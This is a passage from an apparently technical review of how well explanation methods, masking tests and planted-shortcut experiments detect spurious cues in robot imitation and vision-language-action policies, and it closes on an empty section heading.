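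They blame the short recordings. The operator stopped a failing robot after about two seconds, so only 9 to 14% of the frames in a failed attempt show the failure, compared with 64 to 66% for OpenVLA in simulation. To check whether the small number of attempts was the cause instead, they reduced the OpenVLA data to the same number of attempts and still got median AUROCs of 0.86 to 1.00. This makes their explanation plausible, but cutting the simulated failures off after two seconds would have tested it directly.

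The notes were also unreliable. They gave the right failure for 3 of the 8 stove attempts that could be checked and 4 of 10 cup attempts. They described at most 2 of the 8 successful cup attempts as normal. Ahmed and colleagues did not clamp any features on the real robot. MIND finds failures but does not try to correct them.

In the cup task, the robot failed 14 of 22 attempts, and all 14 failures occurred with the same arrangement of objects. Sorting the attempts by arrangement is enough to find this hidden failure mode.

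## Experiments with a shortcut planted on purpose

Nobody could tell whether Kim and Choi's heatmaps were right to highlight a patch of desk, because nobody knew what the policy had learned. Researchers can plant a shortcut so that they have a known answer to check explanations against. They add a spurious feature to the training data, like the marker in the two-input example, and train a controller on that data. They also train a second controller, as a control, on data in which the same feature is random. A good explanation method should pick out the feature in the first controller and ignore it in the second.

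A network may fail to learn the shortcut, so a careful experimenter also breaks the link and checks that the shortcut controller performs worse. Clark and colleagues did this with their watermark. The check shows, without any explanation method, that the controller relies on the feature and that this reliance harms its performance.

The drawback is that the experimenter knows where to look, and the planted feature is usually easy to see and an almost perfect clue. A method that finds it may still miss a fainter clue that nobody suspects.

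### Causal confusion in imitation learning

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard by copying a person. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. Once the network is driving, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the network never brakes. A network that could not see the dashboard would have had to learn to brake for pedestrians, and would drive better with less information.

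The car is hypothetical, but they planted a similar clue, the previous action, in five simulated tasks: MountainCar (getting a weak car up a hill), Hopper (a one-legged robot) and the Atari video games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In MountainCar and Hopper, the clue was an extra input number, which they replaced with noise for the comparison policies. In the Atari games, it was a symbol drawn on the image, and the comparison policies saw the image without it. The demonstrations and network designs were otherwise the same.

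A policy can easily learn to rely on the previous action because experts often repeat it. If an expert holds each action for 20 steps, a policy that copies the last action matches the expert 95% of the time. But when that policy controls the robot, it repeats its first action forever.

All the policies had almost no error on demonstrations held back from training. As the number of demonstrations grew, the control policies approached the expert's reward. The policies with the clue either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or never did. In Pong, the policy with the clue predicted the expert's actions better than the control but earned less reward when it played, so a developer choosing between them by error on held-back data would have picked the worse policy.

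De Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and others on driving in a realistic video game. A policy that received the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better than one that did not, but when driving, it went just over half as far and had almost twice as many collisions. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal confusion. The result fits that explanation, but the cause is less certain than in the five tasks because a recent path contains more than past actions and nobody planted a clue in this experiment.

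### Searching for the inputs to drop

Their remedy is to train policies that use different inputs and see which works. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ possible choices, so they train one network to handle them all. If $G$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which inputs to keep, the policy is

$$\pi_G(X) = f\big([X \odot G,\; G]\big),$$

where $X \odot G$ sets the dropped inputs to zero. The network also receives $G$, so it can tell a dropped input from one that happens to be zero. Training uses a new random $G$ each time.

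They then run the policy with various choices of $G$, record the total reward of each run, and fit a linear regression that gives every input a weight. Suppose the inputs are position and previous action, and the rewards are −200 with neither, −110 with position alone, −200 with the previous action alone and −180 with both. Including position raises the average reward from −200 to −145, so its weight is +55. Including the previous action lowers the average from −155 to −190, so its weight is −35. The search therefore keeps position and drops the previous action.

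In MountainCar and Hopper, the search found the right inputs within tens of runs. For the Atari games, another network first compressed the images into 30 or 50 numbers. With 30 numbers there are over a billion choices of $G$, but the search still improved the policy's performance in all three games. In Pong and UpNDown, the resulting policy matched one trained on compressed images without the clue.

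The compressed numbers have to keep the planted clue separate from everything else. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three inputs together with a random rotation, the reward after 30 runs fell from −137 to −145. The regression also treats each input's effect as separate, so it could drop two inputs that help only in combination. On a real robot arm, finding a good policy would require running many bad ones.

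Later work reduced the need for such runs. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a method that can avoid running the policy during training because it assumes in advance that the previous action causes the problem. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, vary the starting state instead, which a robot's operator can usually do. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never removes an input that influences the expert. They applied it to CartPole, a balancing task, and Reacher, a simple simulated arm.

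For small simulated tasks, the 2019 experiments support all four claims about a feature without using an attribution score. The added input was spurious by design, the policies relied on it, they did worse in closed loop, and removing it restored most of the reward.

### ReCCoVER

Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, extend the idea to reinforcement learning and allow the right inputs to differ from state to state. Their method has five steps:

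1. Find critical states, where the policy expects at least as much future reward as in any state it could reach with one action. If $V(s)$ is the expected reward from state $s$, then $V(s) \ge V(s')$ for every such next state $s'$.
2. Train one network to act with each of several subsets of the inputs, as de Haan and colleagues did.
3. At each critical state, force one input to a different value. Keep the altered state if its novelty, $1/\sqrt{n}$, exceeds 0.9, where $n$ is how often it occurred in recorded runs. In effect, this keeps states that occurred at most once.
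4. Run the original policy and the subset policies from the altered state for a few steps. Flag the critical state if the original does badly and a subset policy does much better. If they all do badly, the change may simply have made the task impossible.
5. Have a person inspect the flagged cases and decide where the policy should use different inputs.

Gajcin and Dusparic tried this in two grid worlds, which are simple simulations on a board of squares. In the first, a taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. They added an input that describes the passenger and normally predicts the destination. To make a policy depend on it, they randomised the real destination input during training. ReCCoVER found 16 critical states and flagged four, all at drop-off, one for each possible destination. It flagged no pick-up states, which is correct because the destination doesn't matter yet.

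In the second world, a car waits at a traffic light behind another vehicle. The policy ignored the light's colour and copied the vehicle ahead. ReCCoVER found two critical states and flagged the one at the light, where the policy drove through on red if the other vehicle did. The suggested correction was to ignore the other vehicle's action at a red light but keep using it elsewhere to avoid collisions.

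These results confirm shortcuts that were already known, and the set-up made that easy. The taxi has five inputs, so there are 32 possible subsets, but Gajcin and Dusparic tried only four. In the traffic world they tried three of 64. In both cases, the subsets they tried included one without the shortcut. Randomising the true input also produced policies that depended completely on the clue, and a policy that used both might be harder to detect.

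The way ReCCoVER chooses critical states could limit its use for finding failures in general. A state just before a collision should have a low expected reward, so ReCCoVER would not normally examine it. A policy that misunderstands a situation may also misjudge the situation's expected reward.

Gajcin and Dusparic trained corrected policies, and ReCCoVER flagged nothing in them. That is fairly weak evidence of repair, because the same detector had flagged the original policies. The corrected traffic policy also trained with a vehicle that sometimes ran red lights, so the better data may explain the improvement. Gajcin and Dusparic describe the work as exploratory and acknowledge that several steps still need a person.

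### Viewpoint and task on a robot arm

The shortcut experiments by Xing and colleagues are closer to current robots. Besides the real-arm test with π0, they ran a series of controlled tests in LIBERO, where a simulated arm had to put a bowl on a plate. They built each training set from two batches, each with its own bowl positions and range of camera angles, and then tested the policies with the pairings of position and angle swapped.

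Xing and colleagues then changed how strongly the angle predicted the position. Widening the range of angles within each batch, or moving the two ranges closer together, let all three models succeed in some of the swapped tests, which they had always failed before. Adding bowl positions to each batch helped the two models that received instructions but not Diffusion Policy, which uses only images. Xing and colleagues suggest that, without words, Diffusion Policy had no good way to tell which differences between images mattered.

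Raters watched videos of the runs and scored each run 1 if the robot clearly did the task that belonged to the viewpoint, 0.5 if its behaviour was mixed or hesitant, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, successfully or not. The scores fell before the success rate rose. A policy could therefore stop using the shortcut and still fail because it had not yet learned the task, which the success rate alone would not have shown.

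The series shows the direction of the effect but not how often ordinary data cause it, because Xing and colleagues chose camera angles near the point where the policies changed their behaviour.

On the real arm, adding the third object reduced π0's average shortcut score from 0.6 to 0. Apparently, weakening the correlation between viewpoint and task was enough, even though some of it remained. If each batch contained equal numbers of demonstrations of its own object and the shared one, the normalised mutual information between viewpoint and task would fall from 1 to 0.4.

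They also tried a repair without new demonstrations, using an image generator to show every scene from the other camera. The score fell to 0.15 and success in the swapped trials rose to 55%, compared with 75% for the repair that used the third object. With 10 trials per condition, the difference between the two repairs could easily be due to chance.

In another real-arm experiment, a banana was always filmed by one camera with a yellow tablecloth, and a watermelon by the other camera with no cloth. Pasting each fruit into the other's scenes reduced the shortcut score from 0.8 to about 0.25. The planted shortcut combined viewpoint, background and object positions, so the experiment does not show which of these the policy used.

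This is much better evidence for robots than the grid worlds, and it covers all four claims. But the evidence comes from swapping the pairings and watching the arm, not from an explanation method. This kind of shortcut might be hard to detect with a heatmap, because turning a camera changes the whole image. If a policy recognised the viewpoint from the apparent shape of the plate, the heatmap would highlight the plate, which would look sensible.

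### Hint pixels in Atari games

An older experiment did test heatmaps against a planted answer. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues trained policies to imitate a strong player of three Atari games in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017). They added a few pixels at the top of each frame whose brightness revealed the strong player's most probable action. For the control policies, these pixels were random.

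Their heatmap comes from a simple intervention. They blur a small spot of the frame and measure how far the network's scores for the possible actions move:

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac12\,\big\|\pi(I) - \pi(I_{ij})\big\|^2 ,$$

where $I$ is the frame and $I_{ij}$ is the frame with a blur centred on pixel $(i,j)$. If two actions have scores of 2 and 0, and blurring the ball changes them to 1 and 1, then $S = \tfrac12(1 + 1) = 1$.

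All the policies did at least as well as typical human players, and Greydanus and colleagues could not tell by watching them play which ones had learned from the hint pixels. The heatmaps differed clearly in all three games, and the hint pixels stood out only for those policies.

Clark and colleagues' result was much less encouraging, because their watermark scored highly even in networks never trained with it. The difference may come from the explanation methods. A network trained with random hints learns to ignore them, so blurring them should barely change its output. With integrated gradients, the choice of baseline can raise a watermark's score. The hints were also a far more reliable clue than the watermark.

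Greydanus and colleagues then surveyed 31 students, who watched one policy of each kind play Breakout, first without heatmaps and then with them.

| Which policy has the more robust strategy? | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| The control | 11 | 18 |
| The one that used hints | 15 | 8 |
| Can't tell | 5 | 5 |

With the heatmaps, 21 students recognised that the shortcut policy relied mainly on the hint pixels. At least three of them still did not choose the control as more robust, so recognising what a policy relies on doesn't always lead people to the right conclusion.

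This is modest evidence that people can notice a shortcut on a heatmap by themselves. The students were probably not told about the hints, since they called them "the green dots". But they were comparing a bad policy with a good one, which a developer with a single controller cannot do. Everyone also saw the heatmaps after the plain videos, so watching a second time may have helped. A group that watched the plain videos twice would have made the experiment stronger.

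### Heatmaps from networks with random weights

A heatmap can look convincing because it outlines the objects in an image, but even an untrained network can produce one that does this. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this by replacing an image classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back. A heatmap that depends on what the network has learned should change as the weights are replaced.

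Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. The maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed. Neither did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM. With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately, but the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised many layers. Anyone who judged the picture by eye, or looked only at the size of the scores, could have mistaken it for the original.

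Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised over 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but some of their heatmaps still highlighted plausible parts of the object.

The tests used classifiers, not robots, but they are relevant to some of the robot studies. Kim and Choi checked their heatmaps with two methods, one of which was guided backpropagation. Its agreement with their main method is weak support if it would have produced a similar picture for an untrained policy. Repeating the tests on their policies would have been easy.

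*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the task. If an image contains one object, the heatmaps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it, even if the method works properly. The paper therefore used images with more than one object and trained separate networks to identify different ones. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and gave different maps for a random network. So guided backpropagation may be less flawed than the original check suggested. The new design is also more informative than that check because the experimenter knows which object the heatmap should highlight.

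A method can pass the random-weight check even if it highlights the wrong pixels. One that gave the most important pixel the lowest score would pass, because its map would also change when the weights changed. Researchers still sometimes read too much into a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises an image classifier's weights, finds that the heatmaps change, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", but the result shows only that the heatmaps depend on the weights.

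### Looking for a shortcut that nobody suspects

Researchers can confirm a suspected shortcut fairly easily by changing the relevant input, such as the camera angle, a passenger's description or a strip of pixels, and watching the result. Discovering an unknown shortcut is harder, and there is much less evidence that explanations help with it.

Greydanus and colleagues report one encouraging example. Their MsPacman agents played badly, and the heatmaps suggested that the policies were not tracking the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the rewards, and they noticed that being caught by a ghost carried no penalty. The scores had already made the failure obvious, so the heatmaps helped to find its cause rather than reveal a hidden failure mode.

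A more worrying case comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past hazards to reach a coin at the end of each level. In 2020, researchers measured how activity in one hidden layer of a trained agent contributed to the agent's estimate of its chance of success. They found patterns in that layer that matched coins, enemies and buzzsaws. To test the buzzsaw pattern, they edited the agent's weights to make it blind to buzzsaws. The share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other losses barely changed.

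That is good evidence that the agent relied on the pattern. But the agent had other ways of detecting buzzsaws, since making them invisible raised the losses to 32.20%. A correct explanation can therefore leave out more than half of what an agent relies on to detect an obstacle.

The attributions also showed the coin raising the agent's estimate of success, as one would hope. In 2021, a different group moved the coin to random places in the level. Their agents and the agent from the 2020 analysis mostly ignored it and ran to the end. The coin had always been at the end during training, so going to the end had worked as well as going for the coin. The 2020 analysis had not revealed this shortcut, even though it used attribution carefully and checked the results by editing the weights.

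Part of the reason may be that the 2020 attributions mostly explained the agent's estimate of success, which does not directly determine its actions. But explaining a better-chosen output would not remove the main obstacle. As long as the coin is always at the end of the level, a reaction to the coin does not show where the agent would go if the two were in different places, and someone had to think of testing that.

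False alarms make an open-ended search even harder. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 controllers have a serious shortcut, and people reading heatmaps flag 90% of those but also 20% of the sound ones. They would flag 45 bad controllers and 190 sound ones, so about four in five alarms would be false. Tests therefore need comparison controllers without the shortcut, and a flagged controller should be tested with an intervention before anyone redesigns it.

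Examining the training data can help researchers decide what to test. Xing and colleagues examined Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot data from many laboratories, and found that only 165 of its 182,158 tasks appeared in more than one dataset. A policy could therefore often infer the task from the laboratory's appearance. In a simulated test, they told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one dataset. All three instead picked up a can of Coke, a task that occurs only in another dataset. The test exposed the failure, but Xing and colleagues do not identify which visual features caused it, and they call for interpretability tools that could.

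## Experiments that mask or alter parts of the scene

A direct way to test whether a policy relies on part of an image is to change that part and see whether the action changes. Greydanus and colleagues did this by blurring a small spot in images from Atari games. Later researchers have blurred random parts of the camera images given to a vision-language-action (VLA) model and put lookalike objects on the table. Such changes give better evidence of reliance than attention maps, but the results still depend on what the researchers replace the original with and how they average the effects.

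### The Interventional Significance Score

*Embodied Interpretability* introduces the Interventional Significance Score (ISS) for VLAs. At one moment in a run, the method does the following:

1. Run the policy on the original camera images and record its action, $a^*$.
2. Draw a random mask on a 7 × 7 grid, where each cell stays visible with probability $p$, and enlarge it to the size of the image.
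3. Replace the hidden cells with a blurred copy of the same image.
4. Run the policy on the altered image and compute the squared change in the action, $\delta_k = \|\hat a_k - a^*\|^2$.
5. Add $\delta_k$ to the total for every part of the image that this mask hid.
6. After $N$ masks, divide each total by $N(1-p)$, the number of times one would expect a part to be hidden.

If $m_i^{(k)}$ is 1 when mask $k$ leaves part $i$ visible and 0 when it hides it, the score is

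$$S_i = \frac{1}{N(1-p)}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big(1-m_i^{(k)}\big)\,\delta_k .$$

This is approximately the average change in the action over all masks that hid part $i$. The method computes maps only every few steps and interpolates between them.

The paper uses 100 masks and sets $p$ to 0.3. In its algorithm, $p$ is the chance that a cell stays visible, which would blur about 70% of the image at a time, but the same number is listed as the mask ratio in its table of settings. Computing one map takes 5.18 seconds, while running the policy once takes 0.079 seconds. The simulated robot needs new actions every 0.4 seconds, so the method is only suitable for studying recordings.

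The paper argues that random masking takes fewer runs than hiding all 768 image patches from the three cameras one at a time. But a 7 × 7 grid has only 49 cells per camera, and hiding those one at a time would take 147 runs, not many more than the 100 used for random masking. A better argument for random masks is that they sometimes hide an object from several cameras at once, so they can detect redundant views. If a policy can locate a cup from either of two cameras, hiding the cup from one of them may change nothing, and one-at-a-time masking would then give both views a score of zero.

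### Why a patch with no effect can score 0.5

Suppose an image has two patches, A and B, and each is hidden half the time. Hiding A changes the action by 1 and hiding B changes nothing. The four possible masks are equally likely:

| Hidden patches | Squared change in the action |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A | 1 |
| B | 0 |
| A and B | 1 |

A's score is the average over the two masks that hide it, $(1+1)/2 = 1$. B has no effect, but its score is $(0+1)/2 = 0.5$ because one of the masks that hide it also hides A, and hiding A causes the change.

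The fix is to subtract the average change when the patch is visible. For B, that average is also $(0+1)/2 = 0.5$, so its corrected score is 0. For A, the average is 0, so its score stays at 1.

*Embodied Interpretability* argues in an appendix that subtracting the overall average change from every score is unnecessary because it would not alter the ranking of the patches. That is right if only the ranking matters, since B ranks below A with or without the correction.

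But the brightness of such a map is misleading. A patch of wall with a score of 0.5 may have no influence, because even irrelevant areas get a background score, which rises with the share of the image that each mask hides. If masks hide 70% of the cells and only one cell matters, that cell scores 1 and all the others average 0.7. The background score also rises when the policy is easily disturbed, so a wall that looks brighter at one step than at another may not have become more influential. π0.5, the VLA in the paper's tests, generates its actions from random noise, which could raise the background score further unless both runs start from the same noise.

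The background level also affects one of the paper's tests of the method. The researchers added noise to irrelevant parts of the image and compared the maps before and after by cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps with the same pattern. ISS scored 0.995, which they took as a sign of stability. But if the noise had moved all the influence from one of the 49 cells to another, the uncorrected maps would still have a similarity of 0.996 with 70% of the cells hidden at a time, or 0.91 with 30% hidden. After the correction, the similarity would be 0. The researchers ran this test on the 200 episodes in which noise had changed the actions least.

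The correction can itself miss patches that affect the robot's movement. If hiding patch A moves a joint by +1, hiding patch B moves it by −1, and hiding both leaves it where it was, the squared changes are 1, 1 and 0, compared with 0 when neither is hidden. For each patch, the squared change averages 0.5 when the patch is hidden and 0.5 when it is visible, so both corrected scores are zero, although hiding either patch alone moves the arm. Keeping the signed change for each joint would avoid this.

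### The Nuisance Mass Ratio

To turn a map into one number, *Embodied Interpretability* divides the image into three regions. The first is the robot's arm and gripper. The second is the task objects and whatever physically supports them, such as the table. Everything else, including walls, reflections and distractor objects, is the nuisance region, $\Omega_{\text{nuis}}$. A simulator can label these regions exactly, but a real robot would need a segmentation model, which would make some mistakes.

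The Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR) is the share of the most influential patches that lie in the nuisance region. If $H^{(k)}$ is the set of top patches at a cut-off of $k$ per cent, then

$$\text{NMR@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|H^{(k)} \cap \Omega_{\text{nuis}}|}{|H^{(k)}|}\right].$$

The formal definition selects the patches that make up the top $k$ per cent of the total score, but the description of the experiments selects the highest-scoring pixels. The background level does not affect selection by rank, so the fault in the two-patch example should not affect the paper's main correlation. It would affect selection by share of the total score, because if B were a patch of wall, it would hold $0.5/1.5$, or a third, of the total without having any effect.

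Even a faultless policy can have an NMR well above zero. In an image of 256 patches, the top 10% is about 26 patches. If the policy responds to only 10 patches, all of them relevant, the other 16 are effectively random. If half of the remaining image is in the nuisance region, about 8 of the 26 would be irrelevant, giving an NMR of 0.31.

The ratio also doesn't measure how strongly the images affect the policy. The paper cites reports that some VLAs keep taking similar actions when their cameras are completely masked. Such a policy would still have a top 10% and therefore an NMR, and that NMR might be low.

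A policy with a low NMR can also be relying on a shortcut. The arm always counts as relevant, so a policy that attends to its own arm and replays a memorised movement could have an NMR of zero.

### Does the ratio predict success?

The main test used the policy π0.5, fine-tuned on 3,600 demonstrations of 18 tasks. The researchers ran it in simulation on those tasks and on 23 unseen ones, of which 13 resembled the training tasks and 10 shared no objects or actions with them. They ran every task 25 times for each of five random seeds. The policy succeeded in about 59% of runs on the seen tasks and 24% on the unseen ones.

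Across tasks, a higher NMR, meaning a larger share of influence in the nuisance region, went with a lower success rate (correlation −0.77). The researchers tried cut-offs of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20% and chose 10% because it gave the strongest correlation. They describe the correlation as only slightly weaker at 1% and 20%, so this choice probably overstates it only a little.

The plot has 205 points, one for each task and seed, but the seeds add little information. In 13 of the 18 seen tasks, the success rate was identical for all five seeds. Treating the data as 41 points, one per task, gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.61 to −0.87.

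A more serious concern is that the correlation might only reflect the gap between seen and unseen tasks. If unfamiliar tasks have both lower success and higher NMR, the two would be correlated overall even if NMR could not distinguish a good task from a bad one within either group. The success rates that *Embodied Interpretability* lists for each task make it possible to check how far this could go. Whether a task was seen has a correlation of 0.49 with its success rate, so an NMR that only separated the two groups could reach −0.49 at most. To reach −0.77, the pooled correlation within the groups must have a size of at least

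$$\sqrt{\frac{0.77^2 - 0.49^2}{1 - 0.49^2}} \approx 0.68 .$$

So a good part of the relationship remains within the groups. The same arithmetic shows that it must hold among the seen tasks, with a correlation of −0.45 or stronger. It need not hold among the unseen tasks, where the correlation could be zero if the one for seen tasks were at least as strong as −0.84. This gap matters because the paper's claim is that NMR predicts how well a policy generalises. One unusual task would also strongly influence any result for the unseen group. The policy removed a USB stick from a computer in 98.4% of runs, while no other task among the ten least familiar exceeded 19.2%.

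The correlation could have other explanations. Tasks with small objects may be harder, and small objects would also tend to raise NMR because they leave more of the image in the nuisance region. Comparing NMR with the region's share of the image would test this. Failure may also raise NMR, because a robot that has missed a cup may reach positions that were not in the demonstrations, where any change to the image disturbs its actions. Measuring NMR over only the first few steps of each run, before good and bad runs diverge, would reduce this problem.

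NMR may still be useful for choosing which tasks to examine first. But the correlation was measured across tasks for a single policy, so it does not show that NMR can be used to identify the safer of two policies or to find parts of the workspace where a policy performs poorly.

### Where a policy is sensitive and what it responds to

A heatmap that highlights the right object does not show which property of the object the network relies on. In *Trustworthy Conceptual Explanations for Neural Networks in Robot Decision-Making*, Sagar, Taparia and colleagues (2024) trained the network of a JetBot, a small wheeled robot, to avoid an orange box. They used 175 images with an obstacle and 175 without, and trained until the network made no errors on the validation images. When they described the training to 20 engineering students, many guessed that the network had learned to recognise orange.

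Their method starts from sample images of a concept, such as darkness. It finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates these images from others, then checks whether moving in that direction favours the decision to avoid an obstacle. The result suggested that the network responded differently to dark and light objects. Sagar and colleagues then varied the brightness of the orange box and confirmed that this changed the network's confidence. Ordinary heatmaps had correctly highlighted the box, but they would not have revealed a potential problem with pale obstacles.

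### Which cue misleads the policy, and when

In *What Matters, When?*, Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) change whole objects and observe the effects in closed loop. They trained ACT, an imitation policy, to pick up an object and put it in a receptacle, using 100 demonstrations without clutter for each of two tasks. In Task 1 the receptacle stayed in one place, and in Task 2 both the object and the receptacle started in random positions. In the tests, they added competing objects that matched the target's colour, its shape or neither.

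These competitors are spurious by design, since they do not change what the robot should do. Chavan and colleagues also measured success at each stage: picking up the right object, lifting it after a correct pick, and placing it after a correct lift. Each condition had 600 simulated runs.

| Task 2 condition | Pick | Lift, after correct pick | Place, after correct lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three objects of the target's colour | 39.2% | 93.8% | 95.5% |
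| Two receptacles of the target's shape | 97.5% | not given | 33.9% |

Without competitors, the policy succeeded in 98.5% of runs on Task 1 and 99.7% on Task 2. Colour misled it most about the object, and shape misled it most about the receptacle. Choosing the wrong object affects the task from the start, while choosing the wrong receptacle does no visible harm until the robot is already holding the right object. In both cases the other stages still mostly worked, so the policy had kept its skill but was applying it to the wrong object or receptacle.

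With one competitor of every kind in the scene, overall success fell to 39.5% on Task 1 and 14.0% on Task 2. The difference came from the placement stage. In Task 2, the policy placed the object correctly in 33.3% of the runs that reached this stage, which implies that about 42% of all runs reached it. That is close to the 39.5% success rate on Task 1, where the policy could place the object without looking for the receptacle.

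The pattern of colour for objects and shape for receptacles may not apply elsewhere. Chavan and colleagues point out that it is specific to the objects they used, and that confirming it would require a fully balanced set of colours and shapes.

They then used the diagnosis to choose repairs. Pasting synthetic competitors into the training images raised success in the fully cluttered scenes to 100.0% on Task 1 and 64.0% on Task 2. A second version was also trained to attend to the object or the receptacle, depending on the stage, and received a cropped picture of each target. It succeeded 94.5% of the time on Task 1 and 88.5% on Task 2. The original policy lacked the information in these pictures, so comparing it with the second version is not entirely fair.

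On a real UR3e arm, the original policy succeeded in 17 of 20 runs on Task 1 and 16 of 20 on Task 2 when there was no clutter. With clutter, it failed all 40 runs, while the second version succeeded in 13 of 20 runs on Task 1 and 12 of 20 on Task 2. The experiment therefore supports all four claims about a feature, although the real-arm samples are small.

A separate cup-selection test checked whether the cropped picture of the target controlled which cup the robot chose. Replacing it with a picture of a distractor raised the share of runs in which the robot chose the distractor from 0–1% to 35–91%. The crop contains no coordinates, so the policy must have used the cup's appearance.

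Chavan and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a medical-instrument task in which the right destination depended on the instrument's condition. A version trained with a visual cue succeeded in 20 of 25 trials without the cue and in all 25 with it. All five failures were in choosing the destination. With so few trials, the result is only a hint that the same kind of diagnosis applies to VLAs.

### Editing the image while the robot works

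BYOVLA, which Hancock, Ren and Majumdar introduced in 2024, edits a VLA's camera images while the robot is running. Chavan and colleagues cite it as evidence that VLAs are sensitive to irrelevant parts of the scene and that altering the images can reduce the problem.

Using software to mask a distracting region in the robot's images could provide better evidence than a heatmap. If the robot fails with the original images and succeeds with the masked ones, the region affected the outcome and not just one action. A fair comparison would also include edits of the same size elsewhere in the images, because any edit could happen to push the robot onto a better path.

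Erasing irrelevant objects from the image does not repair the policy's dependence on them, and it relies on the editor to judge correctly what is irrelevant. An object unrelated to the instruction may still be in the arm's way after the editor erases it.

### Generating a scene in which the controller succeeds

Instead of hiding parts of a scene, Smith and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanation and Causal Inference In Service of Robustness in Robot Control*, start with a scene in which a controller fails and generate a similar one in which it should succeed. Their generator takes an image $x$ and produces an altered image $x'$. Training minimises

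$$0.8\,L_{\text{change}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{realism}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{goal}} .$$

The first term penalises differences from the original image, the second penalises images that a classifier can distinguish from real ones, and the third penalises a predicted result that misses the goal.

Smith and Ramamoorthy tested the generator on a PR2, a two-armed research robot. The robot's left hand had to reach a red cube by moving from object to object, and the controller allowed a move only if the next object was close enough. In one scene, the controller failed because the gap before the red cube was too wide, so the generator added a green cube in the gap. When they put a real green cube there, the robot reached its target. They report that the controller also succeeded in the other generated scenes they show, but they give no count of successes and failures.

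The physical test is valuable because a generated image can work only because of a quirk in a network and be no use in the real world. This was a risk here because the PR2's controller used hand-written image processing, and training the generator required a neural network that imitated it. Moving the real cube showed that the suggestion also worked on the original controller.

The researchers had written the distance rule themselves, so the experiment did not discover an unknown fault. A change that makes a controller succeed also may not identify the only cause of failure. Moving the red cube closer would have worked too. The generator may have added a cube instead because moving one alters pixels in two places.

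A second experiment is more relevant to hidden failures because its controllers were learned. Smith and Ramamoorthy trained three controllers to predict the path of a simulated Husky, a wheeled robot, on an oil platform. The first controller's demonstrations included cones and barriers, the second's only cones, and the third's no obstacles. All three tolerated random noise in the image about equally well, so a noise test would not have distinguished them, but the generated scenes did. Over ten scenes, the first controller needed the smallest changes to come close to a new goal, and the third did worst. The second did worse than the first in both scenes with a barrier, which its training had not included.

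This is a promising way to find gaps in training, although the researchers already knew where the gaps were. The measure also reflects the generator's limits as well as the controller's. In one scene, the controller's new path fell short of the goal because no demonstration contained a layout that would have produced a path that reached it, and the realism term discouraged the generator from inventing one.

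### Blurred images are unfamiliar too

Like marginal Shapley values, masking can create off-manifold inputs. A camera does not normally produce an image with sharp and blurred squares, so the robot's action may change because the image is unfamiliar rather than because the hidden part was important.

*Embodied Interpretability* partly addresses this problem by using blur, which preserves local colours and so is a milder change than a black square, and by choosing the settings that disturbed the actions least. At those settings, the average squared change in the actions was 0.0010 on seen tasks and 0.0064 on unseen ones, making the policy more than six times as sensitive on unfamiliar tasks. This could mean that the policy depended more on particular details in those tasks, or simply that it was less stable there. Choosing settings for their small effect also has a drawback, since a mask that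 hid nothing would have no effect.

Blurring can also leave too much information intact. The yellow tablecloth in the experiment by Xing and colleagues would still be yellow after blurring, so if a policy recognised a batch of training data by that colour, its actions might barely change.

Researchers can address both problems by repeating the test with several replacements, such as blur, a different wall texture and a real image of an empty table. A region that matters with every replacement is a much better candidate than one that matters only with blur. Physical changes, like the competitors that Chavan and colleagues placed in front of the UR3e, avoid artificial images.

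### Shadows and backgrounds can be useful

*Embodied Interpretability* assumes that the arm, the task's objects and their supports contain all the information an expert needs, and treats any dependence on the rest of the scene as reliance on spurious correlations. Its example of a failed cup-stacking run lists shadows among the nuisance cues. But a shadow can show how high a gripper is above the table, and a fixed background can help a policy infer where a camera is pointing.

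Suppose light falls at 45° from the vertical. A gripper 10 cm above the table then casts its shadow 10 cm to the side, and a policy could learn to use that distance as the gripper's height. This works as long as the lamp doesn't move. Similarly, the sway sensor in the earlier camera example improved the controller's output but also made it vulnerable to a fault.

The paper's defenders could reasonably argue that three cameras can measure height without shadows, and that a developer would want to know about the dependence anyway because lighting changes. But these arguments support only the weaker conclusion that a high NMR identifies a dependence to test. Someone still has to judge whether the cue will stay reliable where the robot works.

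Making a policy less sensitive to a scene can also remove something it needs. Chavan and colleagues compared internal activity with and without clutter, and found that it changed less in the policy trained only on pasted competitors than in the version with the extra guidance. Yet the policy without the guidance placed the object correctly in 66.3% of the runs that reached placement, compared with 100.0% for the guided version. Its internal activity also separated left and right receptacle positions less clearly. The researchers describe this evidence as correlational, but it is a good reason not to judge a policy only by how little it reacts to clutter.

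### A changed action may not change the outcome

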